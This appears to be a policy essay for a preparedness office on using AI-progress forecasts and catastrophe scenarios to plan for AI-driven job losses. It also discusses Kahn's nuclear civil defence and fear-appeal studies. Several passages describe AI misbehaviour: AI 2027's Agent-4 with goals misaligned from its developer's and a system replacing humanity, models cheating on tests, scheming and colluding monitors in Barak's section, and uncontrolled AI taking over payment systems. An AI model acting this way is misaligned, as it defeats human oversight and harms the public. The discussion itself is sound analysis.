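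The office cares about clerks' work, but METR mostly tests programmers' work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, so the office can use the growth rate with more confidence than the starting point. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests how large the difference in level could be. Naam compared estimates of METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI doing real work inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improves at the same rate as on the benchmark, it lags by about 21 months. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, which would make the lag grow. His comparison provides little information about Anthropic, which has published less of this kind of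 data.

All these calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 129 days, AI's time horizon grows from 8 hours to 167 in about 16 months rather than 18.6. That difference is small, but the doubling times shrink so fast that the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in about three and a half years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, count disagreement over the shape of this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the method. They add that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automating a programmer's job, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

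### Faster pretraining in 2026

In November 2026 METR reported a sharp change of pace in a different measure, pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how well it does so. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how developers calculate it. They give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". They do the same throughout a text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower loss means better predictions.

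Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss scores for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code had therefore been rising by about 2 per cent a year, and began rising by about 17 per cent a year (e to the power 0.156 is 1.17).

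Dividing the doubling time of 129 days by seven would be a mistake. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working programs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although models became far more useful in the almost three years between them. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how well they use longer output.

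In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects a company catching up, and the curve should flatten. A few more models would help settle whether this explanation is right, but the minister has to decide next spring.

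The office should therefore write at least one scenario with a faster rate. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace supports this more directly than the pretraining data do, though Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI progress in general became twice as fast, at about 65 days per doubling, AI would go from 8-hour to 167-hour tasks in a little over nine months. That is almost exactly the gap the office started with, and the law would be nearly nine months late. Some of the speed-up may already be in the 129-day figure, so assuming a full twofold speed-up is severe. Cotra (2026) describes a more severe case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, saying that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

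### AI 2027 and AI 2040

A growth rate gives a date for one event, but writers of a dated narrative also have to work out what everyone else is doing by then. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 as its best guess about the coming years. The project wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the project also put a lot of effort into filling the scenario with predictions that events could prove wrong.

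The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, a hostile review, goes through its calendar. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finishes training Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research, in late 2025. Agent-2, which never stops learning, arrives in January 2027, and Agent-3 three months later. By September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing research at about 50 times human thinking speed. The story has two endings, and in the darker one a still more capable system replaces humanity. The main assumptions are that AI speeds up AI research enough for each system to help build the next, and that no obstacle on the way takes long to clear. (Measured progress was running at about 75 per cent of the story's pace by July 2026, though its authors have since judged the speed-up from AI itself to be five months ahead of it.)

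Writing at this level of detail forces authors to pick numbers they could otherwise leave vague. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese competitor is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 may not share its goals, but it would lose its lead if it shut Agent-4 down for more than two months. With a two-year lead, it could stop and check. A general warning about "race dynamics" would not have shown how much depends on the size of the lead. A reader who thinks two months is wrong can also say so and work out what would change.

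The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), has a different purpose. It describes its scenario, Plan A, as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it does try to predict what would happen if governments adopted the plan. It draws on tabletop exercises, the team's experience at OpenAI, and conversations with AI company staff and officials. It assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, and that people would lose control of it if the race continued. In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. Four other plans, B, C, D and S, cover the other main ways the United States might respond.

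AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the lead-time test led the team to revise a scenario while writing it. They wanted the two countries to agree to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. But each side would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and much of the technology for doing so did not exist. The team went back and added a crash programme for verification technology earlier in the story, which also changed their view of what governments should do first.

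The dates in *AI 2040* may already be too late. In November 2026 its authors forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. If so, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to achieve what they intended, and the verification programme would have to start almost at once.

The office can learn something similar by writing a one-page timeline of its own. Suppose the bank announces its cuts in March. Staff work three months' notice, so the first claims arrive in June. The official figures for June come out in August, when parliament is away, and the minister cannot introduce a bill until October. Even if nobody is slow, the bill comes at least seven months after the announcement.

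### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project recommends this kind of writing as a test for policies. In scenario scrutiny, someone who proposes a policy has to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether each government or company in the story is doing what best serves its interests. The project thinks most proposals for handling very advanced AI fail this test. Scenario planning explores a range of futures, whereas scenario scrutiny examines one plan at a time.

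One of their examples bears directly on the office, which has to advise on a retraining scheme. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers eventually found new kinds of jobs, so governments tend to reach for retraining again. Now write the story in which AI can do all knowledge work. Displaced office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. Are there enough of those? How long will it take automated researchers to improve robots until they can do the manual jobs too? If the answer is two years and the training takes eighteen months, a former clerk who has retrained as a warehouse worker gets six months' use out of it. (The figures are mine for illustration, but the questions are theirs.)

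The policy failed in that story partly because the story was so severe. In the British government's Transformation Economy scenario, half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and a good retraining scheme might raise that share. The authors accept this kind of reply, since a policy may be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. They suggest that its supporters find the scenario in which it matters and ask how much they had to change their main story to reach it.

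Passing the test proves little by itself, because a determined advocate can usually write a story with a happy ending. The paper compares the test to asking a builder for blueprints and cost estimates. No client would award a contract just because a firm supplied them, but a client could reasonably reject a firm that was unable to.

### One vivid story

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* is persuasive because of its storytelling. He complains that it doesn't seriously analyze alternatives or how likely they are, and that readers come away believing in one nightmare scenario. He also says it never considers working with China, an option that *AI 2040* does consider.

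His objection rests on a rule of probability. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Since no probability exceeds 1, adding a detail can never make a story more likely, and usually makes it less so. People often judge the more detailed story more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same error in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would break off relations. Another group estimated the probability of a break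 in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure.

The office's own story has the same problem. Its five steps run from the launch of a cheap AI clerk to falling tax receipts and rising claims. If each step has a 70 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The story probably feels more likely than that, because each step makes the next easier to believe.

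Marcus also multiplies probabilities. He supposes that *AI 2027* needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5 per cent chance, treats them as independent, and gets about 4 in 100 billion. He chose independence for simplicity, but that assumption is almost entirely why the answer is so low. If the first step has a 5 per cent chance and each later one has an 80 per cent chance once the others have happened, the answer is about 1 per cent, some 270 million times higher. The steps are surely linked, because the scenario describes AI that helps to build better AI.

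The result is only the chance of that particular story, and any detailed story about the next ten years, even a dull one, is very unlikely to come true exactly. A scenario can still be useful when its details are wrong. The organisers of the village fair could discover that the cars would block the ambulance whether or not it rained at exactly eleven o'clock. Marcus's point about dates is stronger. When each step depends on the last, one late step delays everything after it, so a planner who copies the story's final date is relying on its least reliable one.

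The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It calls anchoring on a single scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing one, and notes that people rate events as more likely when they can easily imagine them. It also admits that a story does not show which parts its writers are sure of, because it is awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Its answer is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and turning points, and to favour policies that would work in most of them. *AI 2040* does this only in part, since its alternative plans differ mainly in what the United States does. The office could also vary the speed by writing its story twice with the same five events, once over 31 months and once over nine. If work on a law began at the sign, the law would be ready with a year to spare in the slow version, but lawyers would still be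 drafting it when the claims came in in the fast one.

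## Why a scenario in which nothing helps gives a planner little guidance

In the fast version of the office's story, the law comes too late, but the minister could still have built up a reserve fund or ordered the payment system years earlier. Other scenarios are hopeless for the office because nothing it could have done earlier would help. If AI that nobody controls took over the computers, power stations and banks that a country runs on, people who had lost their jobs would go unpaid whether or not the office had bought a faster way to pay them. This scenario therefore has almost no bearing on what officials should buy, even though it may be the one that worries them most.

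### What a preparation is worth

A preparation is worth the harm it avoids in each scenario, multiplied by the probability of that scenario and added up, less its cost:

V = Σ pᵢ × (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) − C

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i, Lᵢ is the loss in that scenario without the preparation, Mᵢ is the loss with it, and C is the cost of the preparation. Σ means the sum over all scenarios. In a scenario where nothing helps, Lᵢ and Mᵢ are equal, so the term in brackets is zero.

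Suppose the office applies this to the payment system, with three scenarios and invented losses in billions.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss without the system | Loss with it | Probability × loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeless | 0.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Severe but manageable | 0.2 | 100 | 40 | 12 |
| Mild | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

The system is worth buying at any price below 13 billion, and 12 billion of that value comes from the severe but manageable case. The hopeless case adds nothing to the system's value, although it accounts for 300 billion of the country's 325 billion in expected losses without the system. An official could correctly tell the minister that the system would cut expected losses by 4 per cent, from 325 billion to 312 billion, but the minister would probably then decide against a good purchase.

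If the loss in the hopeless scenario were 1 million instead of 1,000, the benefit would still be 13. That scenario contributes zero to the benefit however likely it is, because any probability multiplied by zero is zero.

The probability of the hopeless case still affects whether a preparation is worth its cost, because raising it lowers the probabilities of the other cases. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and the other two probabilities shrank in proportion, the benefit would fall from 13 to about 7.4, and a system costing 10 would no longer be worth having. Among preparations that cost the same, though, the best choice would not change. Even in the hopeless case, the cost matters if the government would otherwise have spent the money on hospitals in the meantime, but not if it would have saved the money for later.

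The argument applies only when a scenario is completely hopeless. If the payment system cut the loss of 1,000 by just 40, the scenario would add 0.3 × 40 = 12, as much as the severe case does. Whether a scenario is hopeless also depends on the planner. An office that pays benefits can do nothing about a war between two other countries, but those countries' diplomats might be able to help.

Some planners distrust probabilities and compare plans by their worst outcomes alone, choosing the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. If the office had only the severe and mild scenarios, this rule would favour the payment system, because the worst loss is 40 with it and 100 without it. Once the hopeless scenario is in the set, the worst loss is 1,000 either way, and every plan ties, including a plan to spend the money on a parade. Counting the cost makes things worse. If the system costs 5, the worst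 outcome is 1,005 with it and 1,000 without it, so a rule that sounds very cautious tells the minister to do nothing. (Comparing plans by regret largely avoids this, since in a hopeless scenario no plan does much better than another.)

### Kahn's postwar states

Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist, made this argument about nuclear war. In June 1959 he testified to the United States Congress in hearings published as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). He complained that most people believed an all-out nuclear war would annihilate both sides and that nothing could be done about it. Senator Anderson told him about a scientist who wanted one plane and one bomb hidden in a cavern so that, three days into the war, he could go looking for the last person alive and drop the bomb on him. Kahn answered that it was "not like that at all,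 so far as we can tell".

About twenty people at RAND worked on the question for an average of four months and concluded that a nuclear war would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe, and that its extent might depend heavily on what a country had done beforehand. Kahn proposed spending an extra $500 million on civil defence, including $100 million on radiation meters and $150 million on finding and stocking buildings that could shield people from fallout. He thought that some inexpensive measures might save 20 to 50 million lives. If we take the lower figure and suppose, for illustration, that such a war had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the programme would save 200,000 lives on average, at $2,500 each, but it would save nobody if no preparation could help.

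The value of planning for nuclear war depended on whether one war could turn out much better than another. Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) included a table headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". It runs from 2 million dead, with an economy that recovers in one year, through 20 million dead and ten years, to 160 million dead and a century. Kahn thought the difference between 40 million and 20 million dead mattered because it meant 20 million lives. A reader who regards every row as the end of the world has no reason to work toward a less deadly outcome.

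Many readers found this monstrous. Edmund Levin's *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), a review of Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi's book about Kahn, quotes the best-known attack, James R. Newman's description of *On Thermonuclear War* as "a moral tract on mass murder". Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks critics like Newman slandered Kahn, but she also accuses him of playing down the scientific uncertainty about whether people could survive. Levin defends Kahn, saying that he openly listed the gaps in his own analysis and wanted above all to make nuclear war less likely.

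Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, replied that critics were treating him like the messenger ancient kings punished for bringing bad news. He asked whether they would "prefer a warm, human error". He also thought people who assumed the worst was inevitable would prepare too little, because preparation would seem useless. In an article he wrote shortly before his book came out, Kahn called the belief in mutual annihilation comforting, and also cheap, because anyone who held it could skip the expense of preparing.

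This reply does not answer all of the criticism. The formula above assumes that a preparation changes losses but not probabilities, yet a government that thinks its people can survive a war might take more risks. Kahn wanted civil defence to have some effect of this kind. In his testimony he argued that it would make a strong American foreign policy more rational and threats to fight over Europe more credible, though he conceded that it might or might not make such a policy more probable. In the office's example, moving one percentage point of probability from the mild case to the hopeless one raises the expected loss by 0.01 × (1,000 − 8), or about 9.9. A preparation that otherwise reduced the expected loss by 13 would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of the hopeless case by a point and a half.

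Another critic, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, objected that Kahn used his scenarios to demand endless preparation without giving any reason to think any of them likely. This is a fair warning for any planner, because the formula multiplies by the scenario's probability. A scenario that will almost certainly never happen is worth about as little as a hopeless one, even if preparation for it would work perfectly.

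### Four futures for nanotechnology

Thirty years later, writers on molecular nanotechnology were also tempted to treat the worst case as the whole subject. K. Eric Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which the Foresight Institute has put online. Chapter 13 begins with what they took to be ordinary expectations, in which technology hardly changes for fifty years and the world grows poorer, dirtier and more warlike. They then imagine the arrival of assemblers, machines that build things by positioning molecules, and describe four possible outcomes.

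In the first scenario, everyone is delighted. Environmentalists want clean factories, patients want cures, and governments and companies rush in without reservations. People use assemblers to build better assemblers in laboratories and hobby shops around the world. A military research group builds a machine that copies itself, and "it eats everything, and we all die".

A planner who stopped reading there would have nothing to do. The text then calls the story absurd, partly because people had already published warnings. The second story involves the opposite mistake. Frightened voters get nanotechnology banned just as it is about to work, but the ban stops only open research. Governments and extremists continue in secret until somebody uses the technology.

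The arms race and the cooperative future that follow are more useful to a planner because they start from similar worlds and differ in a few choices. In the arms race, Japan builds the first molecular manipulator without inviting foreign researchers and keeps its methods secret. This scarcely delays anyone, as a French laboratory soon succeeds and the Americans follow a year later with military money. Strategists on every side then find ways for the leader to strike first, and defences that look possible "in principle, but not in time". The story breaks off in the middle of a sentence. In the cooperative future, researchers publish their results, secret military programmes fall behind because their staff cannot swap information, and the democracies jointly restrict exports of critical technology to dictatorships.

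Comparing these two scenarios shows what a research ministry might do about secrecy, foreign collaboration or export controls. The extinction scenario gives less help with those choices. Still, the paper dismisses it rather quickly. It relies on a forecast that public debate in free countries will examine the dangers thoroughly, which is optimistic, yet the paper treats it as certain. The paper also expected nanotechnology to emerge within perhaps ten to twenty years. Nobody built such an assembler in that time, so the forecast about public debate remains untested.

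### When catastrophe is certain only if someone builds something

Kahn also imagined a Doomsday Machine, which someone would first have to build and which would destroy the world automatically if anyone attacked the United States. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts, lists the six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine is frightening, but nobody could control it once it had started. A civil defence planner in a country that had one could do nothing about the scenario in which it went off, but the same scenario gives a government that has not built the machine a very clear reason not to.

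A catastrophe is unconditionally inevitable if nothing anyone does can prevent it, and conditionally inevitable if nothing can prevent it after some event, such as switching on a machine. People who hear that "nothing can be done" often fail to ask which kind the speaker means. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, means the conditional kind. In *The Problem*, it argues that developing AI smarter than people this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe, and that the main way to avoid this is not to build such AI, at least until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

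A formula that only compares losses misses the value of this advice, which is meant to change a probability. Suppose the office already has its payment system, and some measure shifts one percentage point of probability from the hopeless case to the severe case. The expected loss falls by 0.01 × (1,000 − 40), or 9.6. Shifting a point and a half would reduce it by more than the payment system does. The size of the hopeless loss didn't affect the value of the payment system, but it greatly affects the value of this measure. If that loss were 100,000, each percentage point would be worth about 1,000.

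Whether this helps depends on who is planning. The preparedness office can't decide what a foreign company builds, but the minister might at least argue for a treaty in cabinet. A government that could stop the work would also have to consider what people would lose by waiting. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) starts with some of AI's possible benefits, such as preventing most infectious diseases. Boaz Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, though he speaks only for himself in the essay.

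It is also hard to make a ban work. *Unbounding the Future* tells a suppression story in which a ban fails because the technology needs nothing large or exotic, and mentions a school student who had built a scanning tunnelling microscope for a science fair. By contrast, companies train the most advanced AI in data centres that are hard to hide, but Barak still expects trouble with verification. Inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and a developer might disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. He would still keep a verified pause among the options. If the chance of successful verification is low, a treaty moves fewer percentage points, but at 9.6 billion per point it would not have to move many to be worthwhile.

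Some researchers who take the danger seriously dispute that it is certain. They expect AI to be roughly as able as people for several years, and think work done in those years could make later systems safe. The pessimists answer that safety methods tested on AI too weak to overpower anyone would have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do it. Neither side can settle this by experiment in advance. If work in those years would help, "certain if built" is too strong, and the planner has a different reason to hesitate before dismissing a scenario.

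### When "hopeless" is a misjudgment

Suppose the office thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has misjudged the hopeless case, and that some preparation would halve the loss there. The expected benefit of that preparation is 0.3 × 0.05 × 500 = 7.5, which is more than half of what the payment system is worth in the other two cases together. If the preparation costs 20, buying it would be a mistake. But the office could pay for a study first. If the study could establish whether the preparation works, there would be a 5 per cent chance of learning that it does, and the preparation would then be worth 0.3 × 500 − 20 = 130. The study is therefore worth up to 0.05 × 130 = 6.5.

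Kahn wanted the American government to do roughly this. Less than $200 million of his $500 million was for research, planning and design, the slow, cheap work that should start early under the lead-time test. He thought the government should finish that work before deciding on a shelter programme costing billions, and he expected the designs to cut perhaps three to five years from the lead time of whatever it eventually chose.

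Later research did not settle whether nuclear war was hopeless or manageable. The study *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* concluded that years of research had found no single factor that would rule out recovery, which leaves open whether several factors together could. In 1959 Kahn told Congress that his group believed the country could cope with the fallout, the loss of its 50 or 100 largest cities, or the death of a third of its people, if it faced only one of them. The group had never studied all three together. He thought, without great confidence, that the combined effects would not be decisive in an attack of the size the committee was studying, but he was certain they would matter in a much larger one.

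Kahn was right to worry about combinations of effects. In 1983 scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from any explosion, an effect his group had not included. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), requested by a Senate committee, was already more cautious than Kahn. In a passage reproduced by Atomic Archive, it says that the speed of economic recovery, and even whether a genuine recovery would be possible, are questions that "seem to be beyond calculation". A planner who cannot calculate recovery still has good reason to buy radiation meters, which are cheap and would help after a small attack, but has little basis for promising that the economy will recover within ten years.

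Barak gives a reason to doubt that losing control of AI would be hopeless. He observes that when present models go wrong, the failure is usually related to the task. A model may cheat on a test it was asked to pass, but it does not pretend to take the test while secretly pursuing its own goal. If that remains true, developers can set models to watch one another. If each monitor catches half of all dangerous acts and the monitors fail independently, three would catch 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If the monitors secretly shared a goal with the model they were watching, monitoring would be worthless, however many there were. Barak admits that more capable models might begin to scheme, so he wants developers to check for scheming throughout training, when they have the best chance of noticing it before the models become good at hiding it.

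Planners can also take this reasoning too far. If the hopeless loss were 1 million instead of 1,000, a chance of one in 20,000 that a preparation would halve it would again be worth 7.5. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 20,000 from no chance at all, so a sufficiently terrible scenario could justify almost any expense. The office can guard against this by asking the preparation's supporters to describe each step by which it would work, so that other people can estimate the steps. If the supporters can say only that the catastrophe would be very large, the office should leave the entry at zero until they can explain how the preparation would help.

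### When "manageable" is a wish

Officials may find it convenient to call a scenario manageable, because they can then recommend purchases and don't have to tell a minister that the money would be wasted. Kahn saw this habit in military planning. Wohlstetter quotes his view that the capacity of Western governments for wishful thinking in military and foreign policy was "almost without limit". Kahn also warned against studying only "U.S.-preferred attacks", his colleague Albert Wohlstetter's phrase for attacks that the defences were designed to stop. He pointed out that a sensible Soviet planner might prefer a different attack.

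The warning applies to some of his own ideas. He suggested that New Yorkers could ride out an attack in caverns, which Ghamari-Tabrizi and many other critics found far-fetched. His plans for evacuating cities required advance notice of an attack, so a country that depended on them would have to hope its enemy gave that notice. But he told Congress that the worst defect of civil defence planning was its tendency to concentrate on a single set of circumstances, and he wanted shelter plans for warning times from an hour to two weeks.

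The office also prefers a crisis it can meet, in which claims rise after the new payment system is finished and people fill in the form correctly. In the fast scenario, claims arrive long before the system is ready. Suppose the half-built system cuts the severe loss only from 100 to 90, rather than to the 40 the office assumed. With the scenario's probability unchanged at 0.2, the benefit in that case is 0.2 × 10 = 2 instead of 12. The total benefit is then 3 instead of 13, so the system is not worth its cost of 5.

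It can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project write the severe scenario, ideally someone who would like to see the project fail. That person might start the wave of claims in the week when staff are moving records to the new system, since anyone planning a large fraud would choose that week. If the preparation still cuts the loss substantially, the minister has better grounds for paying for it. The office should be equally strict with colleagues who call a scenario hopeless, because that label can also be convenient, since it excuses them from a lot of work.

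### Working back from the catastrophe

A planner can rework a story in which everything is lost, and Barak shows how to begin. He asks readers to imagine that, within a decade or so, the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and then to ask how it happened. He sorts the answers into groups, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control, and a few people seizing power. He guesses that a disaster would most likely be a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures combine without a single cause. He compares it with the First World War, which no party intended to become a four-year global conflict.

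He gives a rough example, which goes like this:

- AI gets the blame for large job losses, the public turns against it, and the building of data centres slows.
- Computing power runs short, and companies keep it for their richest customers.
- A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic.
- The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only AI companies and the security services use them.
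- China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme, and each side fears the other.
- One side decides that it has a large but temporary lead, and is tempted to strike first.

The story seems to slide towards war when read forwards, so the planner should read it backwards and ask who could still have changed the ending at each step. At the last step, two governments can act, but they have very little time. One step earlier, they could negotiate if somebody had already worked out how each could check on the other. Before that, the American government decides to withdraw new models from the public, which is probably the last decision it could use to change the story without another country's consent. Barak would prefer to keep models on general release, with narrow restrictions and other AI monitoring for misuse. He gives the example of a North Korean intelligence officer,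 who might well try a model that could only refuse to help, but would hesitate if the attempt might expose the whole operation.

The last useful decision sets a deadline for preparation. Suppose the attack comes in March 2029 and ministers have a month to respond. If a plan for narrow restrictions takes six months to write, officials must begin by October 2028, or the government will improvise. Making a late step less likely doesn't in itself help more than doing the same for an early one. If each of the six steps has a 60 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, cutting any one of them to 40 per cent lowers the chance of the whole story from about 4.7 per cent to about 3.1 per cent. Acting on an early step allows more time, while acting on a late one allows better evidence that the effort is needed, but fewer people can do anything about it by then.

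A planner can work backward through the extinction story in *Unbounding the Future* in the same way. Nobody can stop the machine once it is eating everything, but a military group had to build it first, and before that governments let anyone who wanted assemblers have them. A ministry could use a scenario that ends at that earlier point, when the first assemblers work and hobbyists are asking for them.

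The office can rewrite the story of uncontrolled AI taking over the systems that a country runs on so that it stops at a decision the office can make. In the original ending, clerks cannot pay anyone because AI approves every payment and nobody can overrule it. The supplier had removed human approval to speed things up, and the office had written a contract that allowed this. The rewritten scenario therefore stops in the middle of a wave of claims, when the supplier offers to halve the waiting time by taking the last clerks out of the process, and the office has to decide whether to accept. This version suggests keeping an offline record of claimants and a way to pay them by hand, a preparation that nobody had listed.

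One country's payment records would not stop an AI that had taken over everything else. But they would help if the AI merely failed for a month or if criminals got into it, and these cases are much easier to plan for. Human approval, however, slows payments when claims are rising. If this raised the severe loss from 40 billion to 45 billion, it would add 0.2 × 5, or 1 billion, to the expected loss, on top of the cost of the offline record.

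Barak warns that a fix for one scenario can contribute to another. Restricting powerful models may keep them from terrorists but concentrate power among those who still have them, so a planner who has traced the causes of one catastrophe needs to check how the remedy would affect the others. Sometimes a planning office will trace a scenario back to its start without finding any decision that the office itself makes. It should then leave that scenario out when it compares the payment system with the reserve fund, and send it to whoever in government negotiates the treaties.

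## How hopeless and hopeful messages affect people's willingness to act

Kahn's view that fatalists prepare too little is a psychological claim. It could be false even though a hopeless scenario is a poor guide to what a government should buy. Psychologists have tested similar claims since the 1950s, mostly with health warnings. The results matter to the preparedness office because it will have to write to office workers as well as advise a minister.

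### Witte's model

Suppose the office wants clerks to register their bank details now, so it can pay them quickly if they lose their jobs. Its letter could describe how fast AI is taking over clerical work, how quickly registered people will be paid, or both. The best-known theory of which letter would work is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

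As Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people who receive a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. If it seems serious, they then judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). People who believe both try to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen tries to control the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk, or deciding that the warning is manipulative.

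In Witte's model, the critical point is where the perceived threat begins to outweigh the perceived remedy. If a remedy seems moderately good, making the threat sound worse increases action up to that point and reduces it afterwards. A clerk might register her details if she reads that half the jobs in her firm may go, but put the letter in a drawer if she reads that the whole economy will collapse and bring down the government. If the model is right, the office can't make up for a weak remedy by making the threat sound worse.

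The model also gives a reason to avoid too much reassurance. In 1988 American health officials advised 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but hardly anyone responded. People assumed their homes had less radon than average and underestimated how dangerous the gas was. A letter telling clerks that they will probably be fine and the form takes five minutes could fail for the same reason.

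Reassurance can also fail to tell people what they want to know. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told people that their own countries' reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

The model fits less well when the remedy requires collective action. Witte suggests that people who live beside a reactor may protest angrily to manage their fear. But their protest might also control the danger by getting the reactor closed.

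### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Some practitioners conclude from this work that frightening people without offering a remedy can do more harm than good. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a guide for health communicators, warns that such messages "can backfire".

The largest test of that rule does not support it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the group that saw the frightening message scored higher by 0.29 times the typical spread of scores within a group (d = 0.29). This puts the average person in that group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

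In the 92 samples where people were told that the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, the effect size (d) was 0.43 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.55). In the 154 samples where they were told neither, d was 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29), so fear still had an effect without either assurance, but it was about half as large.

This does not quite settle the matter for hopeless messages, because leaving out a remedy is different from denying that one exists. People who read a frightening leaflet about smoking already know that they could stop. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people, many of them from the same studies. The effect was d = 0.35 when messages included the information that the response worked, and d = 0.18 when they left it out. Telling people that they were capable of the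 response made no detectable difference, although Witte's theory requires both beliefs.

Even messages that cast doubt on the response did not backfire on average (d = 0.23). But Bigsby and Albarracín warn against drawing conclusions from this result, which rests on only 17 comparisons with 1,311 people. Researchers seldom run these studies, probably because they consider it unethical to persuade people that protection is useless. The doubts were also mild. One message said that people could catch HIV even while using a condom, which is a much weaker claim than that nothing can protect them.

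Single experiments disagree about whether a frightening message works better when it presents the remedy as manageable, so people can cite a small study to support either view. In a bulimia experiment included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, the frightening message had an effect size (d) of 1.40 when it made the recommended step sound easy and −0.60 when it made the step sound hard. Each figure came from 22 people. In an exercise experiment, the frightening message had a slightly larger effect with no statement about the remedy (1.42) than with statements that it worked and that people could manage it (1.22).

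The averages show little sign of Witte's critical point. Across 21 samples, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05), though the confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.24) is wide enough to include a real loss or gain. Studies that track changes in each person's fear, instead of comparing groups, have found a curved relation between fear and persuasion, which fits Witte's idea better.

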